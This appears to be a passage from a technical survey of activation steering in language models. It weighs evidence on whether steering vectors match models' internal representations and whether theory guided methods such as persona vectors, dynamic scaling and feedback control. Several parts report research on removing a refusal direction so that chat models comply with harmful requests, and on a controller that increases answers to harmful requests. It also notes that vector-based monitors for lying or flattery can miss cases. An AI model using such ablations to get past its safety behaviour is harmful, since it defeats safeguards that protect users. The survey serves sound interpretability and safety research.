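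*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for help with a crossword and the target concept is C/C++ syntax. The model switched to C/C++ early in good sectors but kept helping with the crossword for longer in bad ones.

This shows that the direction of a small deviation matters, but it is weak evidence for the specific theory. A smooth function on a plane is usually higher on one side of a point than on the other, so almost any theory would predict good and bad sectors. The vectors would also tend to share a main axis because training started from the same direction for each one.

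Another test involved gradually removing the part of the steering vector at right angles to each input's axis. Both the concept and corrupted output then appeared only at higher strengths, as the hypothesis predicts. But removing part of a vector also shortens it, so one would expect weaker effects at the same strength even if the hypothesis were false.

The most informative test compared pairs of inputs steered toward the same concept. If an input's difference vector determined its sensitive sector, inputs with similar difference vectors should start showing the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation between the similarity of the vectors and the similarity of the strengths was −0.034, which fits the prediction that the sector is hidden.

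This result also counts against the idea that a concept has a few directions shared by groups of inputs. If it did, inputs with similar difference vectors should belong to the same group and respond alike. However, noisy measurements can produce a near-zero correlation. The strength at which a judge first sees a concept is a rough measure, and the analysis pooled pairs from all 100 concepts, which may need quite different strengths.

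By contrast, Abdullaev and colleagues found that separate vectors for clusters of activations steered better than a single vector. Both results could be right, because a concept such as harmfulness may divide into a few recognizable types, while the best direction for the concepts that Gao and colleagues tested may depend more on the individual prompt.

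## Whether successful steering identifies the model's own representation

Some steering vectors make a model refuse, lie or flatter on nearly every input, and researchers often infer that such a vector is how the model represents that behavior. People who trust this inference can monitor a model for the behavior by checking how far its activations point along the vector. But if the model can produce the behavior without using the vector, the monitor will miss those cases.

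### The case for the inference

The best argument that successful steering identifies the model's own representation is that the effects are specific, graded and reversible. Raj's vectors steer better than random vectors or vectors computed from shuffled labels, and changing the size or sign of the steering strength usually changes the behavior correspondingly. The same vector can often be used to detect the behavior, because activations from texts that show it have larger components along v. It would be a strange coincidence if a vector that both detects and causes a behavior had nothing to do with how the model represents it.

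Graded and reversible effects at low strengths are weak evidence that the vector matches the model's own representation. A smooth network responds almost linearly to any small change in its activations, so even a random vector produces such effects. The way the vector is built also partly guarantees detection. Since v = μ₊ − μ₋, the average of v·h over the positive texts exceeds its average over the negative texts by the squared length of v. Detection therefore counts as evidence only on texts that differ from those used to build the vector.

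Specificity is the strongest part of the case, but researchers usually test it by checking that the model keeps its general knowledge and math skills. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) points out that steering can change closely related behaviors while leaving unrelated abilities intact. It gives the example of steering a model to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A math test wouldn't show whether the model had also started answering harmful requests.

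Steering can also improve results on the target task without improving the model's reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests steering that is meant to repair a model's reasoning on rules that the model already handles well. The steering often pushed the model toward one answer label regardless of the question. On a test where that label is often correct, this bias can be mistaken for better reasoning.

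### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's outputs cannot be used to identify a unique steering vector, even if the steering works perfectly.

1. For small α, adding αv changes the next-token scores by about αJv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each token's score responds to each number in the activation.
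2. Suppose there is a vector v₀ that the scores don't respond to, so Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β.
4. All the vectors v + βv₀ therefore have the same effect, and measuring outputs can't tell them apart.

Suppose the later layers respond only to the first two of an activation's three numbers. Adding (3, 1, 5) then has the same effect as adding (3, 1, 0), although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.53. Adding (3, 1, 50) also has the same effect, although its cosine similarity with (3, 1, 0) is only 0.06.

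The argument assumes a smooth network and a small α, which is reasonable for weak steering. It also assumes that some v₀ has no effect on the scores, which is less certain. J has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token, and only a few thousand columns, so there may be no nonzero v₀ for which Jv₀ is exactly zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that far fewer directions affect the scores appreciably than J has columns, which would make many vectors nearly equivalent. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and their definition requires equivalent vectors to give the same outputs on every prompt, so Jv₀ must be zero for every prompt's J. They argue that the prompts share such directions, but they support this with a diagram and don't measure it.

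Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions the model ignores doesn't settle the question either. Across 200 prompts, they found that activations varied appreciably in only 57 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 139 in Qwen 2.5 3B. If they recorded one activation per prompt, the activations couldn't have varied in more than 199 directions, whatever the model. Later layers also don't necessarily ignore the directions in which activations rarely vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check this.

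In their main experiment, they built mean-difference vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and made an altered copy of each by adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers scored the steered text for the trait. Scores for the original and altered vectors differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. But adding a vector of length 1 changes little if the original vector is much longer.

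They also compared next-token scores, this time using a perpendicular vector as long as v. They measured how far the scores moved when they added this vector to v, and divided that by how far the scores moved when they replaced v with a random vector. The ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, and they take any value below 1 as support. However, replacing v also removes its effect, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if v and the other vector moved the scores equally far in unrelated directions. In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the scores about as far as steering did. The trait scores probably stayed the same because a random change doesn't favor the trait, not because the later layers ignored it.

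Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the mean difference with the main direction of variation in the activations. In Llama, the two vectors for sentiment had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent, but it may also be that neither vector changed the sentiment much. Scores in an earlier version of the paper support this possibility, since the perpendicular vector on its own scored 96 to 102% as high as v.

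The theorem is still a useful warning, but the ambiguity it describes is fairly mild. All the equivalent vectors in the example share the part that matters, (3, 1), and differ only in a part that has no effect. One could choose the shortest, but which one is shortest depends on the model's coordinates, which are arbitrary, as Yao and colleagues' example of rescaled activations shows.

### What would single out one vector

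A workshop version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, names four extra conditions that could make the steering vector unique: the underlying traits vary independently of one another, each activation contains only a few of them, the vector works in several kinds of text, and the vector is consistent from layer to layer. Each condition narrows the choice by adding information that the outputs don't contain. The later version lists the first three as untested.

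The vector that steers a model most strongly can differ from the one that encodes a concept most consistently across kinds of text. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers build from the average outputs of the attention heads that most influence a task. Function vectors taken from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those for the same concept taken from multiple-choice questions. Selecting heads that encoded a concept consistently across formats gave more stable vectors, but these were mostly different heads. The function vectors steered best when the format matched the one they came from.

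Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can do the same thing. They traced refusal through three models and found that vectors built by different methods acted through largely the same connections, even though their cosines with each other were only 0.10 to 0.42. This counts against calling any one of them the model's representation of refusal, because the others work too.

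The methods act through common mechanisms, which also counts against the view that steering is an arbitrary push. Unrelated vectors in models of this size typically have cosines of about 0.02. If two equally long vectors consist of a shared part and unrelated remainders, a cosine of 0.42 means the shared part makes up 42% of their squared length. The shared part is therefore a better candidate for the model's own direction than any whole vector. But Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of steering, so their result doesn't show that the model uses the same connections when it refuses without steering.

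### Whether success shows where a concept is

Researchers draw a similar inference about where a concept is located in the network. If editing a few attention heads makes a model truthful, truthfulness seems to be located in those heads. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using the strongest edits they could find.

They began by applying an established method to Alpaca 7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a mean-difference vector to each. This made the model's answers more truthful and informative than doing the same to 16 random heads, and a gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The result initially looked like strong evidence that the probes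 had found where the model represents truthfulness.

But the mean difference may be a poor vector for heads whose activations don't separate the two kinds of answer. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the vectors to make true answers more likely than false ones. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained vectors worked about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of every attention layer. At the random heads where the mean-difference vectors had failed, the trained vectors often worked as well as they did at the chosen heads.

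They then edited one head at a time. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five each worked as well as fine-tuning when edited, though probes were not accurate at any of the five. If five heads work equally well, success at one of them can't show that the model represents truthfulness there. The result agrees with Sinii and colleagues' finding that trained vectors worked at nearly every layer of a Qwen model.

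The experiment covers one behavior in one model, and the trained edit is more flexible than a steering vector. Even when it changes only one head, its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The probe-chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only rates given answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" rather than for what it writes, but they don't consider this established.

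### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Another approach is to split the vector into recognizable parts. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which have separate features for many concepts. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the matching feature should be among the strongest in its decomposition.

Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed directly from activations seemed to line up with some features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behavior the most and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

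One reply is that sparse autoencoders are the wrong test. They compute a feature's strength in an activation h as max(0, w·h + b), using weights w and a constant b learned from ordinary activations. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes two problems with giving them a steering vector instead.

The vectors it examined were much shorter than ordinary activations, so the constants b largely determined the result. Several different steering vectors had the same top five features as a vector of zeros. The formula also can't give a negative amount of a feature, so if a vector for formal writing works partly by removing slang, the decomposition leaves out what may be an important part of the vector.

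These problems weaken any result that depends on feeding the vector to the autoencoder. If Shukla compared the directions themselves, the problems don't explain why the trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the features. That finding still depends on the features being labeled correctly and being directions that the model uses. Researchers disagree about how good sparse autoencoders are, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can steer better than simple baselines.

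The test would be more informative if steering with Shukla's matching features also produced their concepts. The model would then respond to two nearly perpendicular vectors for one concept, and we would have no reason to call either one the model's representation of it. If steering with the features failed, the cause could be the autoencoder.

### Whether steering recreates the natural activation

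One can also compare a steered activation with the activation the model produces when it performs the task normally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new question. In the correct prompt, each example had the right answer. In the shuffled prompt, they attached the same answers to the wrong examples, so the model couldn't tell what the task was.

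They steered with function vectors. They selected the heads whose average output most improved the answers to shuffled prompts (three in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Llama 3.1 8B) and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts. Unlike a mean difference, a function vector doesn't have an average over negative examples subtracted from it, so it may contain material that a mean difference would cancel.

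If steering recreates the natural state, two other edits to the shuffled run should also work. One copies the activation from the correct run into the same layer, and the other adds the steering vector after shortening it to the length of the natural difference between the correct and shuffled activations. The table shows how much each edit raised the log-odds of the right answer against a wrong one, as a share of the gain from copying the correct run's activation after every remaining layer. Copying after every remaining layer nearly guarantees the right answer, since the final activation determines the output. All edits were made at the last token of the prompt.

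| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the mean difference, correct minus shuffled | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Add the function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
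| Add a random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The last three vectors were as long as the function vector at full strength, which was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Copying the correct activation and adding the function vector at the natural length each had almost no effect. The steering therefore worked without recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces there.

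The mean-difference row is the most relevant to ordinary steering. In Qwen, the mean difference worked about as well as the function vector, but so did the vector for another task, so the effect was hardly specific to the task. In Llama, only the function vector worked. Copying the correct activation amounts to adding one prompt's own difference at strength 1, so adding a mean difference at strength 1 would presumably also have done little.

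However, Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The layers were early, the seventh in Qwen and the eighth in Llama, so the last token's activation may not yet have contained information about the task from the examples. The model's natural representation of the task might then be in other tokens or later layers. The mismatch in scale also doesn't apply to all steering. Braun and colleagues' vectors shifted about two thirds of questions in the intended direction at strength 1, which by definition adds a vector the size of the natural difference.

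When Shih and colleagues added the function vector and subtracted it again a few layers later, the steering effect disappeared. It survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the intervening layers hadn't turned it into a lasting representation of the task. Shih and colleagues also relabeled the answers so that a different label became correct. The unsteered models usually followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with them, so the vector doesn't simply mean "give the correct answer".

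### Evidence for the stronger claim

The same study also contains a case where the inference holds. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token that reported this bit, they added the difference between the average activations for its two values, restricted to at most 16 directions. The text still showed the old value.

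If the model computes from that activation, it should apply the next move to the edited bit. It did so in 80% of test cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. Changing the next move changed the prediction accordingly, so the edit hadn't simply inserted an answer. In Mistral 7B, the rates were 93% and 94%. A mean difference can therefore match a variable that the model uses, at least in a model trained to write that variable down.

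They then built a function vector for the same task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the cosine between the two edits was typically 0.25, and only 6 to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the bit. Later layers might still convert the function vector into the right form. The outputs alone would have given little reason to suspect that the two edits were different.

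Identifying a vector v as the model's own representation of a trait like refusal or flattery takes more evidence than the behavior appearing when v is added. The vector should work at about the natural length, and better than other vectors of that length, including ones for related behaviors. Removing the activations' component along v should stop the behavior on prompts that normally cause it, as Arditi and colleagues found for refusal. Removal is more informative than addition because it tests what the unsteered model depends on, but refusal may also depend on directions that don't represent it.

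The most convincing evidence would be other computations changing as the proposed meaning implies. Suppose a vector makes a model refuse, and someone claims it represents how harmful a request is. The steered model should also rate the request as more harmful, sort it with other dangerous requests, and give a reason that mentions harm, in formats and languages not used to build the vector. If it only becomes more likely to begin its answer with "Sorry", the vector controls refusal without representing harmfulness. Shih and colleagues could run their test because they knew the rule for updating the state. Nobody has written down such a rule for flattery or cheerfulness, so a researcher would first have to specify which later computations should change, and how.

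## Whether theory guided the refinements of steering

Since 2023, people have improved steering several times without knowing what a steering vector represents. Most papers that describe an improvement mention a theory, usually the linear representation hypothesis, but that doesn't show that the theory led to the improvement.

### What counts as guidance

In a strict sense, theory guided a refinement if it came before the change, implied that specific change, and correctly explained why the change beat a simple, well-tuned baseline. The baseline must be well tuned because almost any new method beats one whose layer and strength nobody optimized. The explanation also has to be correct, since a method can win just by having more settings to adjust.

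Often the connection is looser. Researchers may cite a theory as motivation when it only makes an idea plausible. The linear representation hypothesis, for example, suggests that adding some vector should work, but it doesn't determine which layer to add it at, how strongly, or which examples to compute it from. Theorists may also explain a method that already works. People were already adding the mean difference when Singh and colleagues proved that adding it is the smallest edit that makes the two groups' averages match.

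The definition may undercount what theory contributes, since a theory can also save people from trying bad ideas, and those rarely appear in papers.

### From one prompt pair to persona vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, and added the difference to the activations at the start of a new prompt. Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by gradient descent. The main advantage of activation addition was that it needs only two examples and no training.

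Turner and colleagues adopted the existing idea that models represent features as directions, following a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. But they were "surprised" that activations from separate runs could be combined, because nobody had trained the model to allow it. They cite the success of steering as evidence for the idea. They chose their settings by trial and error, usually searching strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, and tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked.

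Their baselines were also weak. In Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, activation addition lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while the prompting baseline raised it to 0.200. A better prompt could presumably have done much better than that baseline.

When the method first appeared in a 2023 blog post, a member of Victor Veitch's lab at the University of Chicago commented that the post was "purely-empirical", whereas the lab's work on editing concepts in image generators stated the conditions under which such edits should work. (Veitch co-wrote the theorem about steering directions at the last layer.) The commenter guessed that some steering vectors in the post had failed because they violated similar conditions.

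In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with two opposite answers. They argued that averaging over many pairs reduces noise in the vector. They also added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt instead of only at the start.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the target answer across seven behaviors was 51% without intervention, 66% with a system prompt asking for the behavior, 68% with steering, and 80% with both. Steering slightly lowered the probability for sycophancy.

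*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. In Gemma 2 2B, 4.2% of outputs were toxic without steering, 4.0% with activation addition and 1.2% with contrastive activation addition. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 5.8%, 5.6% and 1.8%.

Of these early changes, averaging comes closest to being guided by theory, because elementary statistics predicts that it cancels noise. But that is true of any estimate, so it explains little about steering. It also doesn't explain why Taimeskhanov and colleagues later got similar results from ten texts per side. The two methods differ in more than the number of pairs, so less noise may not account for the whole gain.

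Practice also influenced theory. Panickssery and colleagues write that work on activation engineering motivated Park and colleagues' formal treatment of linear representations.

Researchers next began to search for the vector itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues extracted one mean-difference vector per model. Chat models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in a benchmark, but complied with many of them after the researchers removed that direction at every layer and token position. According to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers select such a vector by computing a mean difference for each token position after the instruction, trying the candidates on validation prompts, and keeping the one that works best.

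This step involves no theory of steering. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) still describes trying every layer in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It does give an architectural reason for recording the last token, since attention has by then gathered information from all the earlier ones.

Panickssery and colleagues searched for the best layer using the same steering strength at every layer, although activation vectors grow longer as they pass through the network. They acknowledge that the best strength might differ between layers, and this could change which layer looks best.

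In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are mean differences for character traits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the main change as automating the writing of the contrastive prompts, and they used a similar procedure to build vectors for their own twelve concepts. Automation saves labor, but no theory of steering suggested it. Chen and colleagues also added the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model, so that training would not need to move the model as far toward that trait. None of the four explanations covers training with the vector already added.

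Tail subtraction, a 2026 refinement from *Where Steering Signals Come From*, had a better-developed reason behind it. The idea was that a steering vector should be computed from activations at the point where the model is about to produce the behavior, with the unrelated content recorded there removed. This idea led to the refinement, but it is a hypothesis about where to record activations and doesn't explain why adding the vector works.

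### Steering some tokens more than others

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that don't need it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead decide token by token how strongly to steer. For additive steering, their rule amounts to

h → h + g(h)·αv

where the gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.05, the token gets 5% of the full push.

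The gate is a linear probe at each layer. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, averaging the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They kept only the five directions in which these averages varied most, because a probe with thousands of inputs and 64 examples could separate the two groups by chance.

They tested the method on prompts designed to elicit toxic text and compared it with MERA, CAST and AlphaSteer, earlier methods that also adapt steering to the input. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table gives the resulting toxicity, in percent.

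| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference, same strength everywhere | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Mean difference, dynamically scaled | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, then gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering at strength 1, the model continued with programming code. With the gate at strength 2, it continued the story. But on a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model avoided bananas and wrote nonsense about files and numbers.

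Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue for this method mainly from the observed side effects of steering every input. Theory could also have suggested it, because Singh and colleagues' theorem applies only if one adds the mean difference to the inputs that need it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. They conclude that α should adapt to the prompt, "as proposed in" earlier work by Ferrando and others, so their theorem supports a method that already existed.

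### Changes that started from a theory

Researchers have also derived new methods, such as affine edits, from an account of steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that contrastive activation addition ignores how much of the behavior is already present. If two activations have refusal components of 1 and 4, adding 3 gives 4 and 7, so the same steering strength produces different amounts of refusal. An affine edit can correct for the starting point. The argument implies a specific change to the method, but the best evidence for affine edits is weaker than it could be because Gaintseva and colleagues compared theirs with reflection, not ordinary addition.

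Methods such as *Angular Steering* rotate activations because adding a vector changes their length. But Aparin and Gaintseva found that at high strengths, keeping the length fixed did more damage than letting it grow, so the theoretical reason for rotation turned out to be wrong.

The best examples of theory guiding a refinement involve attention. Torop and colleagues proved that steering an attention block's input forces queries and values to share one steering strength, so they gave each its own. Luo and colleagues' key-orthogonal projection follows from the same algebra and undid most of the damage to math accuracy. But query steering had caused that damage, so this doesn't show that the projection beats a simpler method at a moderate strength.

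Bodin and colleagues' theory implied that researchers should build steering vectors from texts resembling the model's fine-tuning data. But when the team selected examples this way, the resulting vector was much worse than one built from random examples, partly because of an uneven mix of datasets.

### Steering as feedback control

Nguyen and colleagues borrowed a theory from engineering. They treat the layers of a model as steps in time and steering as a controller, like a thermostat, that tries to remove the gap between the actual activations and the desired ones. If e is the average gap at one layer and u is the vector added there, the gap at the next layer is approximately

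e_next = A(e − u) + w

The matrix A describes how the layer transforms small changes, and w is what this approximation leaves out. Mean-difference steering adds a multiple of the gap, so u = K·e. This is called proportional control, and it is known to leave part of the gap in place in some cases. Suppose e is a single number, A is 1, w is 0.1 at every layer and K is 0.5. The gap settles at 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Even with K = 1, a gap of 0.1 remains.

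Control engineers fix this by adding an integral term, a multiple of the sum of all earlier gaps. The sum keeps growing until it cancels w. But it can overshoot, so they also add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the gap is changing. The steering vector at layer k then becomes

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1))

where r(k) is the mean difference at layer k, and the three constants set the weight of each term.

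The theory came first and implied a specific formula. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the reasoning behind the formula by varying its constants. Raising K_i produced most of the improvement, and a small K_d reduced the instability that came with it. But the proof that a gap remains concerns behavior after many steps, and language models have only a few dozen layers, each different from the last. One of Nguyen and colleagues' demonstrations used an untrained model with 150 layers.

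The controller improved only modestly on the closest earlier method, Mean-AcT, which computes the mean difference at each layer after steering the layers before it. Toxic outputs fell from 0.68% with Mean-AcT to 0.51% with the controller in Gemma 2 2B, and from 1.21% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B, with a typical spread between runs of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. In Gemma, Mean-AcT had already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary steering. On a different task, getting models to answer harmful requests, the controller beat the mean difference in each of five models by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points. But the controller has three constants to tune, and its integral term can make the added vector longer, so part of the gain may come from stronger steering.

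### The two-step rule for steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a way to choose α.

1. Raise α until the output clearly degenerates, meaning that nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens or the output hardly depends on the prompt. Call the largest strength before that point α*.
2. Between 0 and α*, choose the strength that shows the most of the concept while keeping the increase in loss below a fixed limit.

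Their theorem about very strong steering shows that degeneration must eventually occur, but it doesn't give the value of α*, which researchers still have to find by trial. They suggest the rule in their conclusion but didn't test it against an ordinary search.

Practitioners were already doing something similar. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths, saw that large ones degraded the text, and limited the range to balance steering effect against text quality. Raj's search for the largest effect within a limit on accuracy loss resembles their choice of range. The rule mainly explains why this practice is sensible.

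### The cases side by side

| Change | Reason given | Measured result | Did theory guide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition from one pair | Concepts are directions | Toxicity score 0.112 against 0.134 unsteered | No, it served mainly as interpretation |
| Averaging over many pairs | Less noise | 1.2% toxic outputs against 4.0% with one pair (Gemma 2 2B) | Partly, through elementary statistics |
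| Searching over layers and positions | Keep what works | Sharp drop in refusals when the chosen direction is removed | No |
| Persona vectors | Automate the prompts | Less manual work | No |
| Tail subtraction | Remove unrelated content | 86% success against 60% (Gemma 2 9B) | Partly, through a hypothesis about where to record |
| Dynamically scaled steering | Avoid steering where it isn't needed | Toxicity of 8.6% against 13.7% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | No, though an earlier theorem pointed the same way |
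| Affine edits | Account for the starting point | Better than reflection | Not established, since the baseline was weak |
| Rotation at fixed length | Extra length does harm | More damage than addition at high strengths | Yes, but the reason was wrong |
| Separate strengths for queries and values | A shared strength is a restriction | Best in 13 of 16 comparisons | Largely, though it has more settings |
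| Key-orthogonal projection | Redirected attention does harm | Math accuracy of 66.6% against 22.5% | Yes, compared with query steering |
| Filtered training data | Vectors should match the fine-tuning data | Steering score of 0.489 against 0.943 for random examples | Yes, but it made steering worse |
| SPLIT training objective | Protect utility while raising preference | 1.65 against 1.56 and 1.64 for an earlier objective | Slightly |
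| Feedback controller | Proportional control leaves a gap | 0.51% toxic outputs against 0.68% (Gemma 2 2B) | Largely, with small gains |
| Two-step rule for α | Very strong steering always degenerates | Not compared with an ordinary search | Not established |

None of the changes that made mean-difference steering popular fully meets the strict definition. The closest, in attention and feedback control, are from 2025 and 2026 and are based on how the architecture processes an added vector. The linear representation hypothesis, which researchers cite most often, didn't point to any particular change in the table.

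### How the mean difference ranks

The most systematic comparison of mean-difference steering with its alternatives is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It took 500 concepts that automated tools had assigned to sparse autoencoder features and used a language model to write examples of each. It allotted 144 examples to each concept, 72 of which showed the concept. The mean difference used all 144, the fine-tuning methods used only the 72 that showed the concept, and the prompts and sparse autoencoder features used none. The tests used Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers in each.

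The steering score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2, so one low rating lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

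They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, using the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
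| LoRA (small trained change to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to make the examples likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered far less well than prompting and fine-tuning. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered worse. This fits the statistical argument that adding a classifier's weights is riskier than adding the mean difference, and it is evidence against assuming that the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for producing it.

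Learned vectors ranked anywhere from last to well above the mean difference. Wu and colleagues forced most learned vectors to have length 1, but they exempted the one that came last because it was hard to steer with at that length, so the constraint doesn't explain its low score. Xu and colleagues trained vectors with better objectives, and these clearly beat the mean difference on ten AxBench concepts. Xu and colleagues' mean-difference scores were several times higher than Wu and colleagues', so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the set-up, but vectors trained with a good objective beat the mean difference in both studies.

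The result for prompting conflicts with Wehner and colleagues' survey, where prompting usually did worse than steering and related methods. As the survey warns, people who propose a steering method have little reason to spend time on the competing prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues also proposed a method, ReFT-r1, but reported that prompting beat it. But their concepts tend to be about particular words or topics, which are easy to request in a prompt. The ranking might differ for traits that a model has learned to resist.

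AxBench also understates how well the mean difference can perform. Its negative examples are ordinary answers to unrelated instructions, and tail subtraction shows how much matched examples can help. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. In the 9B model, the mean difference scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

### Does it matter that engineering came first?

People who think theory can wait have a good case. The mean difference was a lucky or sensible guess, and theorists later found several reasons to favor it. Searching for settings takes little compute, since Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to build a vector. Turner and colleagues report that good settings are stable, so users don't need a new search for every application. A search on held-out prompts also tests the behavior people care about, while the theorems are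 mostly about distances between activations. When researchers did follow a theory, as with filtered training data, the result was sometimes worse than a random choice.

The opposing view is that gains found by trial hold only for the models and behaviors they were tested on. Dynamically scaled steering beat ordinary steering in all three models, but the three earlier adaptive methods beat it in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and did worse than it in Gemma 2 2B. Without an explanation for the difference, someone with a new model has to try every method again.

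In another example, a search over layers and positions found one direction that controls refusal, and researchers took it to be how models represent refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divided refusals into 11 kinds, such as safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but the paper still found several components of refusal after removing directions. The original search couldn't have revealed this because it was designed to pick a single vector for each model.

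Theory also affects which side effects people look for. Panickssery and colleagues tested steered models on general knowledge and found little damage. The algebra of attention predicts that steering will do more harm on tasks where the model has to find information in its prompt, and Luo and colleagues found large losses on such tasks. The two studies used different models and steering strengths, so the earlier results weren't wrong, but the earlier approach gave no indication of which tasks steering would harm.

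The evidence supports the first view about how people found the improvements and the second view about failures. Trial and error is enough when a team can test a steered model on the kinds of prompts it will receive, but it is a poor basis for safety uses, where the prompts that matter are often ones nobody thought to test. So far, theory has mostly explained such failures after the fact. Von Rütte and colleagues found in 2024 that they couldn't steer a model to refuse toxic requests while still answering harmless ones, and the formula that accounts for this appeared two years later.
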